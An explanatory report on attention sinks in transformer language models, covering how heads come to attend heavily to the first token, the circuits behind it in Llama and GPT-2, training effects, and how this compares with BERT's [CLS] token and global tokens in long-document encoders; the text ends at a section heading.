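# Attention to the first token in transformers, and how it compares with the [CLS] token

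## Attention heads, the first position and the [CLS] token

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by repeatedly passing information between its positions. Almost all large language models are transformers. Attention heads pass the information, and in a trained language model many of them put most of their weight on the first position of the input, whatever the text is about. BERT, a transformer that Google researchers introduced in 2018 for tasks such as classifying text, has a special token at that position, written [CLS], and its designers used that token's vector to represent the whole input. This similarity suggests that each of these heads in a language model may also be reading a summary of the input from the first position. Two competing explanations are that the head does nothing or that it uses the first position as a fixed reference signal.

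### What one head computes

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position, numbered here from zero, and enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) points out that one token can affect another's vector only through attention, because the feed-forward network processes each position separately.

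A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the running vector at a position, which is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The paper describes the heads of a layer as working independently, each reading from the stream at some positions and writing to the stream at another. Because outputs are added, a head that outputs a vector of zeros leaves the vector at the receiving position unchanged.

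To produce an output, the head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. The match between queries and keys sets how much each position contributes, and the values are what it contributes. For a receiving position i and a position j that it reads from, the head first computes a score:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. Without the division, scores would tend to grow with the length of the vectors. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

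w(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₗ exp s(i, l)

o(i) = Σⱼ w(i, j) · v(j)

Exponentials are always positive and the denominator is their total, so the weights at each receiving position are positive and sum to one. A head must therefore distribute a total weight of one even when the text contains nothing relevant to it. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses this constraint to explain why so much of the weight goes to the first position. A final learned matrix converts the output to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

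### Causal and bidirectional attention

The sums above run over the positions that the receiving position may attend to, and these differ between transformers. In an encoder such as BERT, attention is bidirectional, so every position may attend to every other. A language model that writes text from left to right has a causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting every forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the forbidden positions get no weight and the weights of the permitted positions sum to 1.

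This example uses an input of four tokens: a start token, "the", "cat" and "slept". All permitted scores are equal, so the mask alone determines the weights. Each cell below lists the weights on positions 0 to 3 in order.

| Receiving position | Causal mask | Bidirectional attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0, start token | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 1, "the" | ½, ½, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 2, "cat" | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
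| 3, "slept" | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

Under a causal mask, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the non-zero attention weights form a triangle. Position zero is the only position that every position can attend to. It is also the only one whose own attention weights are fixed in advance, because it can attend only to itself, and a softmax over a single score gives 1 whatever the query and key are. Neither property holds with bidirectional attention, where every position can attend to all the others.

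The mask is nearly the only architectural difference between the two families. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) made the smaller of their two models the same size as OpenAI's first GPT to allow a comparison, and they describe the two as nearly identical in architecture apart from the masking.

### The BOS token and the [CLS] token

Many language models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text they receive. It has no meaning of its own and is the same for every input. The BOS token often occupies the first position, but during training another token can be there instead. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice of joining training documents end to end and cutting the result into chunks of equal length, so a chunk can begin in the middle of a sentence. Xiao and colleagues note that the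 developers of Llama 2, one of Meta's open models, added the BOS token before cutting the text, which left a mostly random token in the first position.

[CLS] is always in the first position, because Devlin and colleagues put it at the start of every sequence. They use its vector after the last layer as the "aggregate sequence representation". To classify a text, they multiply that vector by a matrix with one row per label and apply a softmax to get a probability for each label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a 2026 survey of fast classifiers, still presents this arrangement as the basic pattern for encoders. Unlike the BOS token of a language model, [CLS] was given this role by design, though training still has to make its vector useful for it.

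### Attention to a position and attention from it

A head's attention weights form a grid like the one above, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each position it reads from. Column zero shows how much the other positions read from the first position, and row zero shows how much the first position reads from them. When researchers report that a language model attends heavily to its first token, they mean that the weights in column zero are large. Large weights there don't show what information the first position holds.

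A token that summarises the input for the rest of the model must attend widely enough to collect the content (its row) and receive enough attention to pass it on (its column). The classification layer can read [CLS] directly, so for that token the row matters most. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) applied this reasoning to the separator token, which marks the end of each stretch of text. They ran the smaller BERT, which has 144 heads, over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator. More than 90 percent of the separator's own attention went to itself and to the other separator in the passage. Clark and colleagues therefore came to doubt that the separator was collecting information about its stretch for other heads to use, since it would then be expected to attend to the whole stretch.

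Attention from [CLS] looked different in the last layer. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, was 3.89 nats. An even spread over about 49 tokens would give the same value, and the passages had at most 128 tokens. One would expect such broad attention from a token that gathers information from across the passage, but the attention weights alone don't show what information the resulting vector holds.

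A causal model cannot have such a row at position zero. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) note in *BOS Summary* that a head's output at the BOS position is that position's own value vector, while every later token still attends to that position. They conclude that later tokens get no information about the input from it, and they change the mask so that the BOS position carries some.

### Splitting a head's output in two

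Because the output is a weighted sum, the first position's share can be separated from the rest. Fix one head and one receiving position after the first. Write a for the weight it puts on position zero and v0 for the value vector there. The output is then a·v0 plus the weighted values of all the other positions. Those other weights add up to 1 − a. Dividing each of them by 1 − a makes them sum to one again, so they define a proper average of the other value vectors, called m. This gives

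o = a·v0 + (1 − a)·m

The equation is exact and holds under either mask. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive its second term and treat 1 − a as a gate, a factor that scales the rest of the head's output. They also show that the gate depends only on how the first position's score compares with the pooled scores of all the others. If three other positions each score 0, a score of about 2.5 on the first position gives a = 0.8.

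The value of a alone determines little, as a small example shows. Let the vectors have two entries, and let m = (2, 1), which has length 2.24. If a stays at 0.8 and only v0 changes, the second term is always 0.2 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2).

| v0 | a·v0 | Output o | Length of o |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0), near zero | (0.08, 0) | (0.48, 0.2) | 0.52 |
| (−3, 4), large | (−2.4, 3.2) | (−2.0, 3.4) | 3.94 |
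| (−0.5, −0.25), opposed to m | (−0.4, −0.2) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the first row, the head's output is small but not zero. About a fifth of m remains, and a would have to rise further to remove it. In the second row, the same attention pattern gives a large output made up almost entirely of v0. Someone looking only at the attention weights could not tell these two heads apart.

In the third row, v0 is not negligible, yet the output vanishes because the first term cancels the second. Something similar seems to happen in real models. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes that many small weights on ordinary tokens add up to an unwanted push in a shared direction, and that the value vector of the heavily attended token counteracts it. The paper reports that setting this value vector to zero moved all the heads with small outputs back into the region where ordinary value vectors point. A head can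 therefore produce almost no output either because v0 is short or because v0 points against m.

### Three readings of the same weight

Each explanation of the heavy weight on the first position can now be stated as a claim about the terms of the equation.

On the summary reading, v0 describes the input. It varies with the content of the text, and a head with a = 0.8 passes that description to the receiving position. The comparison with [CLS] suggests this reading.

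On the no-op reading, the first token's value vector, v0, is close to zero. The head's output is then about (1 − a)·m, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream as a approaches 1. Fu and colleagues in effect assume this when they drop the first term, because v0 had a length close to zero in the ordinary-attention models they measured. The cancelling case also counts as a no-op, since little reaches the receiving position.

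In the reference reading, v0 is the same for every text but not negligible, and the information is in a. Suppose v0 is (−3, 4) for every input. A receiving position with a = 0.8 gets (−2.4, 3.2) from the first term, and one with a = 0.4 gets (−1.2, 1.6). Both vectors point in the same direction, but their lengths differ, and later layers can use the length. *What are you sinking?* (2025) offers a geometric version in which BOS serves as a "universal origin point" and the queries of other tokens keep a high cosine similarity with its key, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction as the key.

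The last two readings are similar in that a can vary with the text and this variation affects the output. In the no-op case, a only scales m up or down, whereas in the reference case the first term also contributes to the output directly. Different heads in the same model can fit different readings because each head has its own value matrix. The same residual stream at position zero can therefore give a v0 near zero in one head and a large v0 in another.

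### Measuring how common the pattern is

Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" for a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its relevance. Earlier papers described much the same thing under other names. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, wrote of "null attention" to the first token of GPT-2, and Clark and colleagues wrote of a "no-op" in BERT. Some later definitions are narrower. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, requires a sink to be uninformative as well as heavily attended, so a token that summarizes the input cannot be a sink by definition. But the survey lists [CLS] among BERT's sinks and also calls it a global semantic aggregator. In this report, an attention sink is any token that draws this much attention, whether or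 not it is informative.

The usual measure is the sink rate, introduced by Gu and colleagues. It is the fraction of a model's heads for which the average of a over all T positions of the input, including the first, exceeds a threshold ε. Both T and ε affect the result. In a causal model the first position always gives itself a weight of 1, so short inputs inflate the average. In the four-token example, where no score favoured the first position, the average is 0.52. With 64 tokens and equal scores it would be 0.07. Gu and colleagues fixed the length at 64 for this sort of reason and chose ε = 0.3, though they grant that there is no principled way to pick the threshold.

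The choice of threshold greatly affects the sink rate. Llama 3 8B has a sink rate of 99 percent at their threshold, while Barbero and colleagues, using 0.8, report 46 percent for its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B. Sink rates from different papers are comparable only if the thresholds and input lengths match.

Barbero and colleagues state that in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 16,128 heads, almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the BOS token. Their table gives a slightly different quantity, the sink rate, which shows that 78 percent of the heads average more than 0.8 on BOS. Taken alone, that rate would put the overall share of attention between 63 and 96 percent, which is consistent with their statement. The pattern also persists in newer designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports it in many of the model's heads, and the first token remained the dominant sink in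 some heads even when the developers added a learnable parameter to the softmax to absorb the spare weight.

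## How heads in a causal model come to attend to the first position

The three readings differ on what a head gets from the first position, but all are compatible with the same account of how it comes to attend there. In the Llama models, the first two layers mark the first position and write a few very large numbers into its residual stream. Normalisation then turns that vector into almost the same key for every text, and the queries of later positions point in the direction of this key. Other models produce the same result with different components.

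### An unmixed vector

While a head's output at position zero is a single value vector, every later position averages several, and averaging cancels much of what those vectors do not share. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, put this into a formula. Suppose that every value vector has length 1 and consists of two parts: one of length α along a direction common to all tokens, and one of its own at right angles to it, pointing in a random direction. If wⱼ is the weight on position j, the expected squared length of the head's output o is

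E‖o‖² = α² + (1 − α²) · Σⱼ wⱼ²

Position 0 has a single weight of 1, so its output has length 1. With α = 0.5, four equal weights give a length of about 0.66, and 64 equal weights give about 0.51. Llama 3.1 8B behaves roughly this way. When Peng and colleagues ran it without a BOS token, the length of the first attention layer's output fell from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.73 at position 4 and 0.59 at position 64.

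Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether the lack of mixing causes the sink. In Llama 2 7B, they blocked the token at position 10 from attending to any earlier token and left the rest of the mask unchanged. Position 10 became a new attention sink, and the same happened in Llama 3 8B. In a second experiment, they kept the original mask and edited the attention output at position 10. They subtracted the average value vector, multiplied the remainder by a factor and added the average back. Larger factors drew more attention to the token, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not produce a sink. Multiplying the whole output changes its length but not the ratio of the remainder to the average, so that ratio seems to matter more than the length.

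In Llama 2, the first layer's heads make the first token more distinct from later ones. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that a token's query in this layer is nearly at right angles to its own key, so the heads favour other tokens over the token itself, but the first token has only itself to attend to. A single neuron in the next feed-forward network separates first tokens from later ones perfectly. Yona and colleagues did not find the same first-layer behaviour in the other models they examined.

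### Massive activations

An early feed-forward network then amplifies the difference. In the Llama models, each neuron in this network computes two dot products with its input, passes one through a gate, multiplies the two results and writes the product to the residual stream along a fixed direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) calls this quadratic amplification, because doubling an input that lines up with both sets of weights roughly quadruples the output.

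Li and colleagues traced this in the second layer of Llama 2 7B (layer 1 when counting from zero). Neuron 7890 in that layer has unusually large input weights. It responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others, and most of its output goes into a few dimensions of the residual stream, such as dimension 2533. This produces a massive activation, a value hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical. Later layers only add to the stream, so the large value persists through the middle of the network.

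Yona and colleagues found the same neuron by another method. They ranked neurons by the size of their contribution at the BOS position, set the top candidates to zero and checked whether the vector there got shorter. This identified neurons 7890 and 10411 in Llama 2, and one or two neurons in an early layer of each of Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

### A nearly fixed key

Before computing queries, keys and values, each layer of these models normalises the residual stream. It divides the vector at each position by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The example below omits the constants and uses four-entry vectors.

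| Position | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| First position, text A | (100, 1, −1, 1) | (2.00, 0.02, −0.02, 0.02) |
| First position, text B | (100, −2, 0, 3) | (2.00, −0.04, 0.00, 0.06) |
| Ordinary token | (2, 1, −1, 1) | (1.51, 0.76, −0.76, 0.76) |

The one large entry sets the divisor in the normalisation and shrinks every other entry, so the two texts end up with almost the same vector at position zero. In layer 2 of Llama 2, Li and colleagues measured a value of 1.26 in dimension 2533 after normalisation, about 263 times the average entry. The key is this vector multiplied by the key matrix, so it is close to a multiple of a single row of that matrix, whatever the text. The value vector is computed from the same normalised vector, so it also varies little.

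The direction of a long vector is also harder to change. Peng and colleagues show that if training shifts the residual stream by a small amount at right angles to it, the normalised vector shifts by that amount divided by the root mean square of the stream. A vector ten times as long therefore turns a tenth as far. Other heads can adapt their queries to a key that changes little from one training step to the next.

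### Queries that point along the key

One might expect a massive activation to attract attention by making the key long. Gu and colleagues found the opposite. In Llama 3 8B, the first position has a much longer hidden vector than other positions but much shorter keys and values. They split the dot product into its factors:

q(i) · k(0) = ‖q(i)‖ · ‖k(0)‖ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the query and the first key. The product of the query and key lengths was comparatively small at the first position, but cos θ was much larger than the cosines for other keys. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 Large showed the same pattern.

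A key's angle to the query can outweigh its length, as an example with invented numbers shows. The queries and keys have 128 entries, and the query has length 20. An ordinary key of length 20 with a cosine of 0.05 scores 20 × 20 × 0.05 / √128, or about 1.8. A first key of length 5 with a cosine of 0.9 scores about 8.0. The softmax gives the first position about 490 times the weight of an ordinary token, so its attention weight is a = 0.83 even with 100 ordinary tokens.

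Heads differ in how closely their queries align with this key. For each head in layer 2 of Llama 2, Li and colleagues compared the first key with the direction along which the query matrix produces its largest outputs. In heads where the two were closely aligned, nearly every token's query had a positive dot product with the first key. Because that key hardly changes between texts, differences in a come from the receiving position's query and the scores of the other tokens.

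### The P0-Sink circuit

Peng and colleagues call the part of this process that happens in the first two layers the P0-Sink circuit, where P0 stands for position zero. To test whether it depends on a special token, they ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 text samples with the BOS token removed. The samples began with different tokens, but after two layers the vectors at position zero pointed in nearly the same direction. From the third layer on, the sink rate was 95.4 percent with or without the BOS token.

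Mistral 7B is an exception, because its sink depends on the BOS token itself. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model's sliding attention window, which prevents later tokens from attending to the first position during much of training.

They also built the separation into new models. Their method, force-sink masking, reserves a few dimensions for position zero. It sets those dimensions to zero at every other position, and sets all the other dimensions to zero at position zero. The models then didn't have to learn to mark position zero themselves. In models of about a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the masking raised the sink rate from 54 to 71 percent, from 68 to 75 percent and from 33 to 76 percent at three learning rates.

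### The GPT-2 circuit

GPT-2 marks the first position more directly than Llama, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector at the input. Its queries also contain a learned bias b, which is the same for every token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows how these two features combine in the 124-million-parameter version. The score from position i to position j includes the dot product of b with the part of the key that comes from position j's residual stream. This term does not depend on i, so a large value at the first position (j = 0) raises the attention to it from every later position.

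The first feed-forward network makes the term large by turning the first position's learned vector into one with extreme values in three dimensions, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The query bias and key matrix together give these dimensions unusually large weight.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then altered the model while it processed 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention weight that tokens in the second half of each input put on the first position, in layers 4 to 11 of 12. This average was 0.563 in the unaltered model.

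| Change | Attention remaining, % of original |
|---|---|
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 3.0 |
| Swap the processed vectors of the first two positions | 6.2 |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 44.7 |
| Skip every feed-forward network | 50.3 |
| Set the key weights to zero in the three extreme dimensions | 65.2 |
| Swap the raw vectors of the first two positions | 99.0 |
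| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 99.7 |
| Set the key weights to zero in three random dimensions | 100.0 |

Both swaps took place after the first feed-forward network, where later layers rely on the processed position vector rather than the raw one. The identity of the first token made almost no difference. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must also contribute, since several of the changes left about half the attention in place.

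Each part of this circuit is missing from some other model that still has sinks. Many models have no query bias. Other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks, and Gu and colleagues found them in a model without position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks through different circuits, so a fix aimed at one component may fail in another model. The circuits may still be broadly similar. For instance, Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that part of the query matrix could replace a missing query bias by responding to a constant feature.

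### Hidden states before a sink forms

In some models the sink appears only after several layers, so researchers can look for signs of it in earlier layers. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) did this for Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B, GLM-4 32B and GLM-Z1 32B, using 50 prompts of 64 tokens per model. They counted a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads put an average weight above 0.3 on position zero. Depth alone would predict much of when a sink forms, so they compared prompts only within the same model and layer.

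They measured the spectrum of the hidden states by stacking the vectors of all tokens into a matrix, subtracting the average token and computing the singular values, which describe how the differences between tokens spread over different directions. They then tried to predict which prompts would form a sink in the next layer. Current attention alone gave an average precision of 0.857, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and adding the spectrum raised it to 0.913. In a stricter analysis that ranked prompts separately in each layer, the signal was clearest two to three layers before the sink. However, on 372 further Qwen3 prompts, the confidence interval for the gain two layers before the sink included zero, so the spectrum is not a reliable early predictor.

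In Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for ten prompts and at layer 7 for forty, but the jump to massive activations came at layer 6 in both groups. Activations of that size therefore cannot have caused the ten early sinks. Yang and Song counted an activation as massive if it was at least 10,000 times the median, and other thresholds between 2,000 and 20,000 gave the same layer.

To test for a causal effect, Yang and Song changed the singular values after a layer had computed its attention, then measured attention in later layers. They compared the results with random changes of the same size. Moving the singular values towards the pattern of prompts close to forming a sink weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1. In GPT-OSS 20B, moving them in a learned direction strengthened later sinks in all 30 test prompts. Pushing the singular values in opposite directions changed the measure of sink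 strength by only 0.008 in Qwen2.5 and 0.015 in GLM-Z1, compared with 0.056 in GPT-OSS. In Qwen2.5, the next layer's attention to position zero rose or fell with the match between queries and the first key in 97.7 percent of cases. The changes therefore seem to act through the key and query geometry that Gu and colleagues measured.

### What training contributes

Sinks develop during training, although the mask is there from the start. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million non-embedding parameters, on 5 billion tokens for 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the sink rate ended at 18 percent. Larger models can take much longer. In Peng and colleagues' billion-parameter models, the sink rate after 20 billion tokens was 36 percent with a BOS token and 10 percent without one. After 100 billion tokens, the rates were 77 and 80 percent,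 respectively.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the slow start without BOS comes from competition between two tasks. Position zero must act as a sink and also help predict the next token, and the prediction is harder when the first token varies. If so, removing the prediction task at the BOS position should help sinks form. In their experiments, removing it lowered the sink rate at two of three learning rates and raised it at the third, which gives the explanation little support.

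Gu and colleagues also varied the optimisation. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its default reduced the sink rate to 3 percent. Training four times as long at that lower rate raised the sink rate only to 6 percent, even though the model predicted text better than the default one. Good prediction at this scale therefore doesn't require many sinks. Raising weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the sink rate to 41 percent, but very strong weight decay damaged the model and removed the sinks. Sinks also didn't develop when the model was trained on only 50 or 100 million distinct tokens over the same number of steps.

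Changing the training data can move the sink. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second position of every training sequence, 69 percent of heads had a sink there and none had one at the first position. When they put random tokens in the first two positions, the sink also moved mostly to the second. The causal mask makes the first position easy to recognise, but a model can learn to use another position as the sink.

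Changes to the training objective and the mask had similar effects. When the model had to predict only the tokens after a five-token prefix, the sink could fall on any token in the prefix. When each token could attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole text and did not appear on the first token of each window. This fits the account above, because a token at the start of a later window has already taken in information from earlier tokens.

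Many changes to the architecture made little difference to whether sinks formed. Gu and colleagues found sinks with all six ways of handling position they tried, including no positional encoding, and with every type of feed-forward network they tried. When they moved the normalisation to after each sublayer, the sink rate was still 14 percent, and massive activations appeared just before the normalisation.

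Two changes did remove the sink from the first token. One gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. Heads directed their spare attention to this key instead. 73 percent had a sink there, none had one on the first token, and the massive activations disappeared. The other change replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately, so the weights need not sum to one. This cut the sink rate to 0.4 percent, and forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to one raised it to 30 percent. In a billion-parameter model, the sigmoid reduced the rate from 45 to 2.5 percent. The requirement that the weights sum to one therefore strongly affects whether a sink develops.

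Li and colleagues instead kept the softmax and rescaled each head's output to a standard size at every position. In models of 152 million parameters, this largely suppressed the sink and cut the layer-averaged ratio of the largest entry to the average entry from 83 to 34. Length may therefore matter while the circuit develops, even though extra length alone did not create a sink in the trained Llama 2.

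### Repeated tokens

A long run of one repeated token can be used to test this account. The average of identical vectors is the same vector, so if a model recognises the first position by its unmixed vector, it should also treat later positions in the run as first positions. Gu and colleagues prove that this happens when the whole input is one repeated token and the model adds no position vectors at the input. Every position then has the same hidden vector in every layer, so every position has the massive activations.

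When the input was one token repeated, the sink rate fell from above 90 percent to zero in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, which don't add position vectors to their input. In GPT-2 XL, which does, the rate fell only from 77 to 62 percent. When Gu and colleagues swapped the position vectors of the first and tenth tokens in GPT-2 XL, the sink moved to the tenth token.

Yona and colleagues used the same mechanism to explain why some language models drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat a word many times. Earlier researchers had used this failure to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. The repeated word follows an ordinary prompt, so the vectors of its copies are not identical at first. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of repeats grows, the prompt's share of the attention shrinks towards zero and the last token's vector approaches the vector it would have if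 it were the only token. Creating a sink this way took about 450 repeats in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

The repeated tokens activated the same neurons as the BOS token, and setting those neurons to zero shortened the vectors in both cases. In Llama 2, different first-layer heads mark different groups of tokens, and two different tokens from the same group, such as "Sch" and "Com", were enough to produce unusually long vectors at both positions.

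Yona and colleagues also wrote a patch that holds neuron 7890 at an ordinary level everywhere except the first position. The patch stopped the drift in the examples they show and changed Llama 2's scores on five standard benchmarks by less than one percentage point. They do not know why repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks in Llama 2, or how the misplaced sinks lead a model to reproduce its training data.

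## The view that the first position summarises the sequence

The circuits in Llama and GPT-2 explain how heads come to attend to the first position, but not what the heads get from it. The summary reading is that they get a description of the whole input, carried by v0 in the equation o = a·v0 + (1 − a)·m. The best evidence for this reading comes from encoders, where the first position can attend to the entire input and designers train it to collect information.

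### Gathering and broadcasting

In an encoder, information can pass through [CLS] in two steps. In one layer, a head at position zero spreads its attention over the text and adds a weighted average of the tokens' values to the [CLS] vector. In a later layer, any token that attends to [CLS] receives a value vector computed from that average. The feed-forward network in between processes the [CLS] vector separately from the other tokens and can turn the average into something more useful, such as an estimate of whether a film review is favourable.

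Suppose that one entry of each vector records how favourable a word is, and that the value matrices leave this entry unchanged. A review has three words with entries 0, 3 and 1, and [CLS] starts at 0. With equal weights of ¼, the head's output at [CLS] is 1. For a second review with entries 0, −3 and −1, the output is −1. In the next layer, a head with a = 0.8 adds 0.8 to the receiving word's entry in the first review and −0.8 in the second, before the smaller contribution from m. Even the neutral word's entry now reflects the tone of its review, and the head can obtain this information by attending to a single position. If models work this way, heavy attention to [CLS] is an efficient way to give every token some global context.

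*Learning to Explain* (2026), a paper on which words drive BERT's decisions, uses attention in both directions. For each word, it takes the weight from [CLS] to the word and the weight from the word to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads of the last layer, which gives 24 numbers. It interprets the first weight as [CLS] extracting information from the word and the second as the word relating itself to the task. The second interpretation is doubtful in the last layer because the classifier reads only the final [CLS] vector. Anything that other tokens take from [CLS] in that layer cannot affect the decision.

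### How BERT trains [CLS]

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on two tasks. In the first, the model had to recover 15 percent of the tokens, most of which were replaced with [MASK]. The model predicted each token from the final vector at that token's position, so this task did not use the final [CLS] vector. The task could still shape the [CLS] vectors in earlier layers, where other tokens may attend to them.

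The second task, next-sentence prediction, does use [CLS]. The model receives two stretches of text, A and B. Half the time B is the text that followed A, and half the time it comes from a random place in the corpus. The model has to predict which from the final [CLS] vector, and the finished BERT was right 97 to 98 percent of the time. Training on this task therefore pushes the heads at position zero to collect whatever distinguishes a true continuation from a random passage. That may not be much, because a random passage will often be on a different topic. Devlin and colleagues state in a footnote that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

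Fine-tuning is further training on the user's task. It adds only the classification matrix, which has 1,536 weights for two labels in the smaller BERT, and updates these together with the model's existing 110 million. The error signal enters through the [CLS] vector and flows back to every position, so training can also alter the value vectors of ordinary words to make them more useful to [CLS]. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the smaller BERT averaged 79.6 when fine-tuned this way, against 75.1 for OpenAI's GPT. The two models also differed in their masks and training tasks, so the gap cannot be attributed to [CLS] alone.

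The idea is also used outside text. *Learning to Unscramble Feynman Loop Integrals with SAILIR* (2026) applies a transformer to algebraic expressions from particle physics and adds a [CLS] token to summarise each whole expression. That transformer has no positional encoding, so only its learned vector distinguishes [CLS] from the other tokens. An encoder's summary token therefore doesn't need to be first, whereas the sinks in the Llama models depend on the first position having nothing before it.

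### Which tokens feed [CLS]

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured where the content of BERT's vectors comes from. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, asks how much the vector e(j) at position j in some layer would change if the input vector x(i) changed slightly. They take the length of this gradient and divide it by the total for all input tokens:

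c(i, j) = ‖∂e(j)/∂x(i)‖ / Σₖ ‖∂e(j)/∂x(k)‖

The result is the share of token i in the vector at position j. Brunner and colleagues computed it for the smaller BERT, without fine-tuning, on 408 sentence pairs with an average length of 58 tokens. The median share of an ordinary token's own input in its vector was 30.6 percent after the first layer and 10.7 percent after the last. Most of the remainder came from nearby tokens, although the model could attend to the whole text.

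[CLS] was an exception, because the largest contributions to it came from the middle of the input, around the separator between the two sentences. The two tokens on either side of the separator contributed most, and the second sentence seemed to contribute more than the first. Brunner and colleagues attribute this pattern to next-sentence prediction, for which the boundary between the sentences is an obvious source of evidence.

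This is good evidence that [CLS] collects information from a distance. It also suggests that what [CLS] collects depends on its training task, and that the pre-trained vector is far from an even summary of the text. However, the shares always sum to one, even for a vector that hardly responds to the text. They therefore show which tokens influence [CLS] most compared with the others, but not how much information about the text its vector holds.

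### Global tokens in encoders for long documents

In BERT, any two tokens can attend to each other directly, so information doesn't have to travel through [CLS]. Such full attention requires n² scores per head for a text of n tokens, and BERT-style models typically stop at 512 tokens. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) extended the limit to 4,096 by restricting most tokens to a window of neighbours. It gave a few tokens global attention, so that they attend to the whole text and the whole text attends to them. These tokens are [CLS] for classification and all the question tokens for question answering.

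With 4,096 tokens, full attention needs about 16.8 million scores per head. Windows of 512 tokens reduce this to about 2.1 million, and making [CLS] global adds only about 8,000. Information can then cross the text in two layers through [CLS]. With windows alone, it can move at most 256 positions per layer, so it would need 16 layers, and the smaller BERT has only 12. Beltagy and colleagues also gave global attention its own query, key and value matrices, which they report were critical for the best performance.

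One token with global attention may be enough for classification. *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (2022) found that giving more tokens global attention did not improve the F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, though a few extra global tokens made training more stable.

Ainslie, Ontañón and colleagues (2020), in *ETC*, used a separate set of global tokens, typically one for each sentence. An ordinary token can attend to the global tokens and to ordinary tokens up to r positions away, so two distant words can exchange information only through intermediaries. With g global and n ordinary tokens, the number of scores is

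g(g + n) + n(g + 2r + 1)

If g and r stay fixed, this grows in proportion to n instead of n². Setting both to 1 gives the Star Transformer, an earlier design in which each token attends to its immediate neighbours and to a single token that summarises the whole input.

Ainslie and colleagues also trained the global tokens directly to summarise sentences. They hid all the words of some sentences but kept those sentences' global tokens, and trained each one to match the vector a global token would have if it were computed from the hidden sentence alone. They point out that Longformer's global tokens have no comparable pre-training and have to learn their role during fine-tuning.

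Both designs show that a token can act as a hub when the mask leaves few other routes. They are weaker evidence about models with full attention, where a hub is optional. Some newer encoders handle longer texts without a hub. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a classifier built on ModernBERT, which uses full attention in every third layer and windows of 128 tokens in the others, so distant tokens can still attend to each other directly. The classifier scores each possible answer at a [MASK] token placed in front of that answer, rather than reading its decision from [CLS].

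### A bracket classifier traced head by head

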